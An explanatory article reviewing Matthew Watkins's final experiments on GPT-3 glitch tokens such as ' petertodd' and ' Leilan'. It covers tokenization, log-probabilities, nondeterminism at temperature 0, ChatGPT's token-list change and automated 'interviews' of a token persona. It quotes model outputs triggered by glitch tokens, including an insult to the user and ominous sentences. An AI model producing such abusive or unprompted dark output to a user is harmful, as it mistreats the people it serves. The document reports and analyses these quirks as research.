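# "' petertodd's last stand": Matthew Watkins's final experiments on GPT-3 glitch tokens

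## The ' petertodd' token and the GPT-3 models that were shut down

*′ petertodd’’s last stand* is a post by Matthew Watkins about the final experiments he ran on GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models, before the company shut them down. It appeared in January 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers often publish informally. Most of the experiments concern ' petertodd', an entry in GPT-3's vocabulary that made the models produce strange and often dark text. Watkins wanted to settle questions left over from a year's work on such entries. The post also reviews that year's work and makes a "gentle protest/appeal" to OpenAI to let researchers keep using the models.

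OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire its older text-completion models, including every GPT-3 model Watkins worked with. It shut them down on 4 January 2024.

### Tokens, embeddings and glitch tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and GPT-3 reads and writes each token as a single unit rather than letter by letter. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a fixed list of 50,257 tokens, in which ' petertodd' is number 37444. The space at the front is part of the token, because the tokenizer usually attaches the space between two words to the second word. Watkins keeps the space and the quotation marks to show that he means the token and not any person called Peter Todd.

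The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that describes a point or a direction in a space of many dimensions (4,096 in GPT-J, an openly available model with the same token list). The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them as the token appears in the text, so that tokens with related meanings tend to end up close together. A token that almost never appears gets few useful adjustments, and training hardly adapts the rest of the network to it either.

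This is the usual account of glitch tokens, which are tokens that a model cannot repeat or handle normally. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) describe them as vocabulary entries that are nearly or fully absent from training, and note that they occur in many different models. Willison (2025) pointed to a batch of them in two models released after GPT-3, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, where requests to repeat ' Nameeee' could return an emoji or a mathematical expression.

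A model's vocabulary can include tokens that the model had little or no training on, because developers fix the token list before training, using a separate procedure. The GPT list comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring chunks that occur together most often in a body of text. Each join adds a token, until the list is full. A string is added only because it is frequent in that text, and the procedure doesn't check whether it will also be frequent in the text used to train the model.

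The best-known case is ' SolidGoldMagikarp', the username of a prolific poster on a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The name appeared often enough to become a token. When users asked ChatGPT to repeat it in January 2023, it responded as if the token were the word "distribute". In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suggested, as a possible, partial explanation, that OpenAI had curated the training text more heavily than the text used to create the token list, and had probably left out many of the Reddit threads, game logs and shopping-site code that these strings came from.

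Later counts support part of this. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), the LessWrong writer Lao Mein searched OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found ' SolidGoldMagikarp' zero times and ' petertodd' 29 times, so ' petertodd' was probably rare in training rather than missing. Lao Mein doubts that deliberate exclusion explains most glitch tokens and describes another way they arise, in which a chunk of text becomes a token only because a longer token is built from it. For example, ' practition' occurs 13 times in OpenWebText, against 9,942 for ' practitioner', because the tokenizer nearly always uses the longer token when it can.

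The string ' petertodd' comes from the online handle of Peter K. Todd, a Bitcoin developer. It is unclear how the handle became common enough to earn a token. Greg Maxwell, another Bitcoin developer whose handle became the glitch token ' gmaxwell', guessed that the cause was a harassment campaign against both men on Reddit. The abuse could have been in the text used to build the token list and then filtered out before training. Another commenter objected that OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 mentions no such filtering and no earlier dataset, and that ChatGPT could write good short biographies of both men. The lack of an earlier dataset would also be a problem for Rumbelow and Watkins's account, which requires the token list to have come from different text than the training data. The dispute matters little for GPT-3, because it inherited GPT-2's token list but was trained on a different collection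 of text, so some mismatch was almost guaranteed.

### The January 2023 discovery

Jessica Rumbelow and Watkins came across the glitch tokens by accident, at the London office of SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Rumbelow had asked Watkins to help sort GPT-J's token embeddings into clusters, and the tokens nearest to the cluster centres kept turning out to be the same few odd strings. These strings lay close to the average position of all the tokens. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' was 0.063 away from it, where most tokens are at a distance of about 1. (Closeness to the centre later proved a poor test for glitch tokens. In GPT-2 XL they tend to lie unusually far out, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could check there.)

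Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. A second pass with ChatGPT cut the failures to 374, of which they classed about 133 as "truly weird". The other 241 were often fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

Watkins was also testing suspects by hand, and had noticed that a small change of wording, or even of quotation marks, could produce a completely different reply. All his prompts so far had been polite. He decided to try a ruder one (only later did he notice that he had left the "Please" in), and the next token on his list happened to be ' petertodd'. The prompt was "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!" The model was davinci-instruct-beta, with the temperature set to 0. It spelled out a sentence letter by letter, in capitals with hyphens between them. Without the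 hyphens, the reply was:

"NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!"

A Google search found no results for that exact wording, and the same prompt produced nothing noteworthy for the other glitch tokens. Still, this was one striking line from a great many attempts. Politer requests to repeat ' petertodd' had produced "N-U-T-S-A-N-D-B-A-L-L-S" and "N-U-T-M-A-N", neither of which is ominous.

### Temperature and log-probability

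Temperature is the setting for randomness in choosing the next token. At every step the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each token in the list. The software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the front-runners: at 0.7, which Watkins used for most of his large batches, a token that was twice as likely as a rival becomes about 2.7 times as likely. At 0 the likeliest token should win every time, so that the same prompt always gives the same text.

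In practice, the output at temperature 0 varied. In early 2023 the "immediately!" prompt produced two outputs about equally often, the second being an endless "N-n-n-n-n". Watkins explained that the formula cannot divide by zero, so the software must use a tiny positive temperature, which leaves room for chance when two tokens are nearly tied. A commenter on *′ petertodd’’s last stand* corrected him. In the commenter's tests the top-scoring token always won, but the scores shifted slightly between runs. This could be because graphics processors often sacrifice exact repeatability for speed, though the commenter did not claim to be certain of the cause. Under either explanation, a near-tie early in a reply can change the rest of the text.

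OpenAI's interface also reported log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a token, so raising $e$ to that power gives the probability back. In late 2023, for example, Watkins recorded −0.2615 for a line break as the first token after the "immediately!" prompt, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.2615}$, or about 0.77. His post labels these figures "logits", but they behave like log-probabilities, because the five converted values add up to 0.94, leaving 0.06 for all other tokens. Watkins rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1, which raises the line break's value to 0.82. He calls such rescaled figures quasi-probabilities.

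### Three GPT-3 models

Watkins's results come from three models, and they differ a good deal.

davinci is the largest GPT-3 base model. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, with no further training to follow instructions or be polite. A plain request for a poem rarely gets a poem out of it.

davinci-instruct-beta is an early version of davinci that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. Watkins picked it for that reason, and because he assumed OpenAI would leave it alone now that attention had moved to ChatGPT. (By late 2023 some of its outputs had changed.) Requests for poems about ' petertodd' brought page after page of bleak verse about decay, tyranny and nothingness, along with some cheerful poems and some about cryptocurrency.

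text-davinci-003 is a later and more polite instruction-following model of the same family. Watkins finds its writing insipid. When asked for a poem about ' petertodd' it usually produced pleasant lines about something else, most often another glitch token, ' Leilan'.

Only davinci is a base model, so most of this work is not base-model research. The "NOTHING IS FAIR" line, for example, came from davinci-instruct-beta.

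### The April 2023 experiments

Watkins collected the results of several more months of prompting in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, published in April 2023. The easiest results to count come from a test in which he asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from a given body of stories was most closely related to ' petertodd'. The prompt set up a conversation with a helpful AI assistant, asked for only a name, and ended where the name should come. He ran it 250 times for each body of stories, at temperature 0.7.

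| Setting | Most frequent answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor Who | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55 |
| Star Trek | Q, 131 | The Borg, 11 |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious, 93 | Jar Jar Binks, 40 |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort, 89 | Albus Dumbledore, 25 |
| The Lord of the Rings | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71 |
| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22 |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48 |

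The answers clearly lean towards villains. For the Bible, adding the Devil, Lucifer and the Antichrist brings the total to 112 of 250. But Watkins gives no matching counts for a made-up name as a baseline, and a model prompted to name one character for a meaningless string might well name a famous villain fairly often. The Hindu answers look more like a ranking by fame, with Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma on top. Watkins suggests that The Master scores so high partly because Doctor Who, unlike most of the other settings, has one clear hero and one clear enemy.

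The pattern also depends on the model. In text-davinci-003, the same kind of prompt produced the priest Melchizedek for the Bible, Snape for Harry Potter and C-3PO for Star Wars, none of whom is the main villain.

Watkins did print controls for a separate test, run on text-davinci-003, of whether the model linked ' petertodd' with artificial intelligence. One control was "petertogg", an invented string that looks much the same but is not a token. The other was ' gmaxwell'. The figures are the approximate shares of replies that mentioned AI:

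| Prompt | ' petertodd' | "petertogg" | ' gmaxwell' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about it | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| What if it steered human civilisation? | almost 60% | 4% | 4% |

Almost a quarter of the replies to the last prompt also named Ultron, the robot villain of Marvel comics, who appeared in none of the control replies. Watkins grants that a prompt about steering civilisation invites answers about AI, but the controls used the same wording, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

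This is better evidence than the character counts, and ' gmaxwell' is the more useful of the two controls. It is also a glitch token and a Bitcoin developer's handle, so neither fact is enough by itself to produce the link with AI. It also counts against Watkins's later idea that online hostility towards Peter Todd in the training text helped give the token its dark associations. By Maxwell's own account, he was a target of the same hostility, yet ' gmaxwell' glitches in a much less remarkable way. However, this is only one comparison token, and the two handles may have appeared in quite different contexts in GPT-3's training text.

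## Rerunning the 2023 prompts: the same model gave different answers

Watkins reran his old prompts mainly to keep a record of the model's replies. Someone online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had made up their findings, and nobody would be able to check once OpenAI stopped offering the models. So in late 2023 he decided to record his screen as davinci-instruct-beta produced its most notorious replies, but some of them had changed.

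The table compares two prompts at temperature 0. The string '?????-?????-' is another glitch token. The table omits the hyphens between the letters of the ' petertodd' sentences.

| Request | Early 2023 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat ' petertodd' "immediately!" | "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" in about half of runs, an endless "N-n-n-n" in the others | "NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT IS NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT…" in about half of runs, an endless "N-n-n-n" in the others |
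| Repeat '?????-?????-' | "You're a fucking idiot." every time | The same insult in 3 of 100 runs, the correct string in 97 |

Watkins doesn't say how many early runs "every time" is based on, but Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had also demonstrated the insult on YouTube.

By December 2023 the model was repeating '?????-?????-' correctly almost every time, which also overturned Watkins's earlier explanation of the insult. He and Rumbelow had at first called these strings "unspeakable tokens" because GPT-3 seemed unable to produce them, and he had taken the insult for a way of evading an impossible request.

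### Correcting the probabilities

Watkins wanted to know whether the model could still produce the old sentence. In an appendix to *' petertodd's last stand*, he went through the sentence piece by piece, listing the five most likely next tokens at each step. The probabilities he lists are too high, some by a lot.

Watkins took the interface's figures for logits, so he believed he needed the scores of all 50,257 tokens to calculate a true probability. OpenAI supplied only five, and he used quasi-probabilities instead.

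But the figures were log-probabilities, which already take all the tokens into account. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for this kind of interface, and *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial dated two weeks before the shutdown, both describe them this way. Watkins's numbers are consistent with this, since the five converted values in each of the 16 lists in his appendix add up to less than 1.

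With $\ell_i$ for the reported figure and $p_i$ for the true probability, Watkins's quasi-probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\ell_j}} = \frac{p_i}{p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5}$$

The rescaling keeps the five tokens in the same order but inflates all their probabilities. The inflation is larger when the five tokens' combined probability is smaller, and in the appendix that total ranges from over 99% down to about 15%. Watkins came close to noticing this when he compared his quasi-probabilities for a different set of prompts with 1,000 sampled replies and found that the real frequencies were generally about half as large. We would expect this if the top five tokens held about half of the total probability.

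### The route back to "madness"

Watkins gave the model the prompt and the start of the old sentence, then let it continue. When its output departed from the old sentence, he looked at the five most likely next tokens, added the old sentence's next token by hand, and ran the model again from there. The table shows the seven points where he reported the candidates, with the probabilities corrected.

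| Text so far ends in | Likeliest next token | Token Watkins chose | Its quasi-probability | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR- | E (0.197) | I, ranked second | 0.264 | 0.191 |
| WORLD | line break (0.398) | hyphen, ranked second | 0.382 | 0.366 |
| WORLD- | O (0.568) | O | 0.705 | 0.568 |
| MA- | K (0.208) | D, ranked third | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| MAD | hyphen (0.964) | hyphen | 0.969 | 0.964 |
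| MADNESS | line break (0.390) | hyphen, ranked second | 0.381 | 0.370 |
| MADNESS- | line break (0.326) | exclamation mark, ranked second | 0.277 | 0.205 |

The sentence has 41 tokens from the "I" after "FAIR-" to the exclamation mark, counting each letter and hyphen separately. The model ranked 36 of them first. So Watkins is right that the model could still produce the old output, and needed only to pick its second- or third-ranked token occasionally.

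Even so, the output was unlikely. The seven probabilities multiply to about 0.0005, or roughly 1 in 1,900. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, it would finish the sentence this way at most that often, because the other 34 tokens could also have gone differently. The figure assumes the opening "NOTHING IS FAIR" is already in place.

The choice after "MA-" is the most interesting because it determines whether the world is one of madness. K had a probability of 0.208, N 0.203, D 0.182 and G 0.161. When Watkins let the model continue from "WORLD-", it produced "OF MANIPULATION" about half the time and otherwise a garbled loop beginning "OF MAKE BITTER". By late 2023, at least, the model gave about equal probability to several endings, including "madness", so it's hard to read much into the exact word.

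The reconstruction is flawed because the model's actual reply began with a line break and an opening quotation mark, but from the second step onwards the prompts printed in the appendix have only the line break. This probably affected the results. "FAIR-E-" led to "NOW THAT IS NOTHING IS FAIRE" in the ordinary runs, which had the quotation mark, but to a line break and then "Nothing is fair" in normal writing in the appendix. Line breaks were also the main obstacle at three of the five points where Watkins had to overrule the model, and the model may be less likely to start a new line inside an open quotation. The true path could therefore have been easier than the table suggests, or just different.

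### The route back to the insult

Watkins did the same for '?????-?????-', where the correction makes a bigger difference. After "You're a", he gives " jerk" a quasi-probability of 0.30 and the swear word 0.19, and comments that at a non-zero temperature the model is "quite likely" to swear at this point. The corrected values are 0.043 and 0.028. The top five tokens together hold only about 15% of the probability, so none of them was very likely.

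Watkins's route to the insult cannot be the one that produced it in 3 of 100 runs. Those replies began with two line breaks and then a quotation mark. When he added the second line break by hand, he got only more line breaks, so he put the quotation mark after the first line break. The model gave the quotation mark a probability of about 0.0003 there. Multiplying the token probabilities through "idiot" gives the whole route a probability of about two in a billion at temperature 1.

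The 97-to-3 split is more informative than the reconstruction. At temperature 0, a minority reply can appear only if two candidates score so closely that tiny disturbances sometimes reverse their order. So the insult and the correct answer were probably almost tied at some point in the actual generation. If so, a very small change in the model's scores could have turned an insult that appeared every time into one that appeared 3% of the time.

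### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Rumbelow and Watkins had already reported in early 2023 that many glitch tokens produced varying replies at temperature 0. When asked to repeat ' guiActiveUn', for instance, the model answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. They guessed that glitch tokens left several candidate tokens almost equally likely, so that rounding errors inside the model could change which one it chose.

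That guess fits Watkins's figures better than the explanation he gave a year later, that the software has to use a tiny positive temperature in place of zero. The log-probabilities of "E" and "I" after "FAIR-" differ by 0.0275. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds in favour of "E" would be $e^{27.5}$ to 1, or nearly 900 billion to 1, yet he saw the two continuations about equally often. He also saw the log-probabilities shift between runs, enough to put "I" ahead of "E", and in the appendix he too attributes this to rounding. The commenter who corrected him had also observed such shifts.

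Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first addition, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. This rounding can explain why the same calculation gives different results only if the order changes between runs. A common theory was that it changes because the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order.

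Horace He argued against this theory in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time, and a language model producing text normally uses no operation that depends on which core finishes first. The main cause is batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on how many there are. The same prompt sent twice can get slightly different scores if the server is busier the second time.

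To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the fix the same month.

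Thinking Machines did not test GPT-3, and OpenAI has its own software. But the 992 to 8 split is similar to Watkins's 97 to 3, and the explanation fits what he and the commenter both saw, a slight drift in the scores that changed the text when the top scores were nearly tied. OpenAI's reference page describes a setting for requesting repeatable output, with the warning that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

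### Further tuning or different machinery

Batch size can explain why replies varied from one run to the next, but it explains less well why the typical reply changed between January and December. Watkins concluded that OpenAI must have tuned davinci-instruct-beta further, since "some of its parameters must have been altered". He couldn't see why the company would bother with an outdated model it was about to retire. He considered whether OpenAI was covering up an embarrassment, but thought it unlikely because the company had much bigger concerns.

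A commenter suggested that the hardware or software running the model had changed instead. That could plausibly alter the answers even if every parameter stayed the same. Thinking Machines notes that a calculation that always repeats exactly on one machine may give a different value with another graphics processor or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of graphics processors could significantly change a model's replies, even when the model always chose the most likely token.

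Most of Watkins's evidence fits such a small change. At four of the five points where he had to replace the model's top token, that token was less than 15% more likely than the one he wanted. At the last point, the exclamation mark, it was about 60% more likely. That gap is harder to explain by rounding, although the missing quotation mark may explain it.

The "N-n-n-n" reply also recurred, as did the first 13 letters of the sentence and, occasionally, the insult. Glitch tokens are a good way to tell models apart. In the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user described using them this way, reporting that text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp', while its predecessor, text-davinci-002, answered "disperse". The recurring replies therefore suggest that December's davinci-instruct-beta was the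 same model as January's, or a very closely related one.

One observation points towards a larger change. Watkins writes that the earlier model would have stopped after the exclamation mark. In late 2023, the model gave the end-of-text marker a probability of only 0.13, against 0.79 for a line break, and went on to repeat the sentence in ordinary writing. But the missing quotation mark makes this comparison unreliable too, because the original reply closed its quotation before it ended, and the appendix prompt had no open quotation to close.

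The answers seem more likely to have changed because the model was running on different systems, mainly because the alternative is that OpenAI retrained a model it was about to switch off. But light further tuning could have produced the same results. Log-probabilities from January 2023 for a range of ordinary prompts would have helped to decide, since retraining might have changed them by more than rounding can, but the appendix has only the December figures.

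### ChatGPT's sudden immunity in February 2023

Watkins had already changed his mind about a similar puzzle. On 14 February 2023, while the glitch tokens were getting a lot of attention, ChatGPT stopped malfunctioning on them. It could now repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp', and its poems about ' petertodd' became bland verse praising the Bitcoin developer. Rumbelow and Watkins announced that ChatGPT "appears to have been patched", and Watkins was still calling it a patch in April.

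By January 2024 Watkins thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched ChatGPT to a model with a different token list, of about 100,000 entries, than that it had been reacting to the glitch tokens. The new list has no ' petertodd' token. He still thought, as he had suggested in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, that ChatGPT was now receiving the name in three pieces, ' pet', 'erto' and 'dd', all of which it could handle normally.

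OpenAI's own records fit the revised view well. On 13 February, one day before the change, OpenAI updated the model on the free plan "in order to serve more users" and moved paying users to a faster version formerly called "Turbo", according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A few weeks later, it announced a ChatGPT model for developers, gpt-3.5-turbo, in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* lists that model under the new token list and davinci under the old one. The release notes don't mention tokens, so the link between the February update and the new list is still an inference.

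The strongest evidence against a deliberate patch is ' davidjl', part of the username of another of Reddit's counters. Rumbelow and Watkins had included it in their published list of glitch tokens, so a company that wanted to fix the embarrassing tokens would have known about this one. But ' davidjl' is also in the new token list, and in January 2024 both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still failed to repeat it.

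## What the model wrote about instead of ' petertodd', and the ' Leilan' interviews

Before the shutdown, Watkins also returned to text-davinci-003's tendency to change the subject when he asked for a poem about ' petertodd'.

In April 2023 he had counted the names in 2,000 of the resulting poems, all from the same prompt at temperature 0.7. Of the 2,000, 1,042 mentioned ' Leilan', 488 ' Pyrrha', 485 ' Skydragon' and 168 ' Tsukuyomi'. Only 12 mentioned ' petertodd'. That is 0.6%, which *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* misprints as 6%. (The counts add up to more than 2,000 because some poems contain several names. One that the model announced as a poem about Skydragon ends up praising Leilan.)

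All four replacements are glitch tokens too. Watkins had often seen GPT-3 respond to a prompt about one glitch token by writing about another, so these deflections may partly reflect a model's general difficulty in telling apart tokens it has hardly trained on. But he wanted to know why ' petertodd' led to these few names so often, when casual tests with made-up names just produced bland poems about those names.

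### Where ' Leilan' came from

Leilan is a character in Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. OpenAI built its token list from text that included log files from the game, which made the characters' names look far more common than they were. ' Skydragon' and ' Tsukuyomi' come from the same game, though Tsukuyomi is also a traditional Japanese moon god. ' Pyrrha' probably comes from the web series *RWBY*.

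In the game, Leilan is a winged woman with flaming swords. She and her siblings represent Chinese constellations, and hers is the red bird. A comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a post about the origins of glitch tokens, suggests why her name became one: some of her siblings' names, such as Haku, also appear in plenty of other text, and early versions of the game called Leilan "Suzaku".

No traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan, but GPT-3 usually described Leilan as one. Watkins had each model complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times at temperature 0.7. The table shows how many completions mentioned each theme.

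| Theme | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| Motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| Fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| War | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| Love | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Moon | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Watkins suggests that some of this comes from Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria. People there would have worshipped Ishtar, a Mesopotamian goddess of love, fertility and war, so the two names may have appeared close together in GPT-3's training data. This explanation fits text-davinci-003 well but not the other two models, which hardly ever mentioned Mesopotamia and still often produced a goddess. The game is full of characters named after gods, which may be enough to explain the goddesses.

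The phrase "the archetype of" also makes a grand answer more likely, and Watkins reports no figures for other names put in the same sentence. Leilan was not always a goddess. When text-davinci-003 replaced ' petertodd' with ' Leilan' at the start of a tale, the character was a brave, noble man about 20% of the time.

### The test with 4,608 prompts

For the final test, Watkins wrote 96 versions of the request, some polite, some threatening and some absurd. He combined each with 48 kinds of text, including psalms, dad jokes, obituaries and YouTube comments, to make 4,608 prompts. Each prompt set up a conversation with a helpful, friendly AI assistant and ended on the word "about" in the assistant's promise to write the text, so that the next token would usually name the subject.

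Watkins did not have the model write the texts. He recorded only the five likeliest next tokens and converted them into quasi-probabilities, which were about twice the true probabilities where he checked. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* gives these results for the three leading tokens:

| Token | Average over all prompts | Range of its 100 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| ' Skydragon' | 0.2215 | 0.504–0.615 |
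| ' Leilan' | 0.2168 | 0.687–0.902 |
| ' Pyrrha' | 0.1096 | 0.422–0.675 |

' Skydragon' and ' Leilan' are effectively level on average, since the uneven inflation from the rescaling could have produced the tiny gap between them. But ' Leilan' sometimes dominated, with its 100 highest scores all above the highest score for ' Skydragon'.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the April count, in which ' Leilan' appeared in twice as many poems as ' Skydragon'. That count covered only poems and included any mention of a name, while the new test covered many kinds of text and counted only the announced subject.

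The wording of the request often changed what the model substituted for ' petertodd'. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to the goddess ' Leilan', while a request for a warning to help with "my evil plans for world domination" led to the robot villain ' Ultron'. Both substitutes suit the requests, so some of the pattern probably reflects the request more than anything the model had learned about ' petertodd'. Running the same 4,608 prompts with ' gmaxwell' or an invented name would have helped to separate the effect of the request from that of the token, but Watkins reports no such run.

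GPT-4 wrote the summary of themes, which linked ' Leilan' with uplifting and spiritual requests, ' Skydragon' with fantasy and the future, and ' petertodd' with humour and direct demands. It's hard to learn much from this summary because it contains no numbers and uses "creative" in describing all seven tokens it covers. But Watkins published the raw results, so anyone can calculate averages for each kind of request.

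In a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a reader reported asking text-davinci-003 for words associated with every known glitch token. The replies for ' petertodd', ' Leilan' and ' Skydragon' all involved mythology or particular gods, so the model may have swapped the names because it associated them with similar things. But the replies for 'attRot', which looks like a variable name from a computer program, also involved mythology, so the theme isn't limited to the tokens that interested Watkins.

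### Interviewing ' Leilan'

Watkins had collected many megabytes of dark text about ' petertodd', hoping it would add to the case for slowing AI development. By his own account, it had no such effect. He spent his last weeks of access collecting a similar amount of ' Leilan' text, which he thought might help researchers find the same character in later models.

He automated the process with two models, GPT-4 as the interviewer and GPT-3 as ' Leilan':

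1. The program sent GPT-3 an introduction and an opening question, followed by the name ' Leilan' and a colon. GPT-3 wrote the answer.
2. The program removed any extra text after the answer, such as a question that GPT-3 had written for the interviewer.
3. GPT-4 received the transcript, with instructions to play a warm and curious podcast host called K and write the next question.
4. The program added this question to the transcript and sent it back to GPT-3.
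5. The cycle continued until GPT-4 replied "BAIL". Its instructions were to do this if the interviewee stayed extremely repetitive, uncooperative or incoherent over three or more questions, or if the text broke out of the interview format.

Both models could process only a limited amount of text at once. When a transcript became too long, the program replaced part of the middle with "...[corrupted text]...". This kept the introduction, the first few exchanges and the most recent ones in GPT-3's prompt, and left at least 750 tokens for its answer.

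Watkins used all three GPT-3 models, which produced rather different characters. Base davinci wrote poetic proclamations and sometimes switched into Tibetan, Arabic or upside-down text. In one session its ' Leilan' said that its "natural habitat is not in physical space, but in language". Davinci-instruct-beta gave similar answers but tended to end the session early. Text-davinci-003 wrote sober spiritual advice and would keep going indefinitely. In the final hours Watkins took over as interviewer and asked ' Leilan' who she really was. More than once, the entire answer was ಠ_ಠ, a disapproving stare made of text characters.

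The interviews filled more than 6,000 pages, which Watkins later organised into 600 transcripts and published. He doubted he would ever read them all, but thought the passages he had read showed enough "coherence of character" to support the idea of an archetype.

The interviews are weak evidence for this, because the introduction had already described the character. In it, Watkins told GPT-3 that ' Leilan' had emerged from an AI model in 2026, that the model might have inferred archetypes from its training text, and that prompts containing the name often produced lunar goddesses, compassion and fierce protectiveness of children. The opening question quoted a poem that called her a goddess. When ' Leilan' later described herself as a goddess who had sprung from an AI model, GPT-3 was largely continuing the story it had been given.

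Watkins used GPT-4 as the interviewer partly to avoid accusations that a human had asked leading questions, but GPT-4 also asked many leading questions. In one session it asked whether mindfulness, yoga or meditation could become central to daily life in a future society. Text-davinci-003 answered that it could envision a future that included "mindfulness, yoga, and meditation".

The best way to test whether the token made any difference beyond the introduction would have been to give the same GPT-3 model the same introduction with an ordinary name, such as Diana. Watkins doesn't report doing this. He did run the program with GPT-3.5 soon after the shutdown and found that the character "noticeably disintegrated". This could be because GPT-3.5 has a different token list or because it differs from GPT-3 in other ways.

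Watkins accepts that the set-up would have produced interesting text even without a glitch token. He also says he may have been experiencing pareidolia, the tendency to see faces and other patterns in random shapes, and writes that this "remains to be decided".

### The archetype hypothesis

Watkins offers an "admittedly vague hypothesis" based on the psychiatrist Carl Jung's idea of archetypes, figures that recur across the world's myths and dreams. He suggests that GPT-3 learned at least two archetypes from its training text, a Shadow-Trickster mixture and a Great Mother Goddess, and represented each as a direction in its embedding space. He supposes that the embeddings of ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' happened to lie close to these directions, so putting either token in a prompt pushed the output towards its archetype.

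He compares the effect to that of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its output towards a theme or mood. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. If $h$ is such a list, steering replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. In 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues showed that a vector taken from a short prompt about weddings could make GPT-2 XL bring weddings into unrelated text. Willison, in *Control vectors*, describes another method, which runs a model on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to act extremely happy and extremely sad, and extracts the main difference between the resulting activations.

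The comparison fits some of Watkins's examples. In davinci's folktales, a duck paired with ' petertodd' might meet the Devil or suffer eternal torture, while a duck paired with ' Leilan' was more likely to find a little girl who nursed it back to health. But ordinary words also affect a story's tone. A story about a murderer and a duck will probably be darker than one about a nurse and a duck. The folktales suggest that GPT-3 had learned associations for the two tokens, but not that it stored them as archetypes.

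Chance also probably doesn't explain why the tokens lie near those directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Between a random vector and a fixed direction in $d$ dimensions, its size is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. A token still near its random starting point would therefore barely align with any particular archetype.

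If the tokens did line up, training must have moved them. Watkins suggests that the training data could have included ' petertodd' in hostile arguments about Bitcoin and ' Leilan' among the names of gods. That is plausible, but any word gets its associations this way. A model trained on a few examples of ' Leilan' among gods can write about a goddess without having a direction for the Great Mother.

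The substitutions are also slightly awkward for the hypothesis. If the two tokens represent opposing archetypes, it seems odd that text-davinci-003 so often replaced one with the other. The hypothesis could still be right, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and can have similar embeddings. But if that explains the substitutions, they are poor evidence that the tokens are opposites.

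### Looking for the archetypes in open models

With GPT-3's embeddings, Watkins could have built a goddess direction from ordinary words and tested directly whether ' Leilan' lay closer to it than other rare tokens did. OpenAI never released the embeddings, so he and his readers had to look at other models with the same token list.

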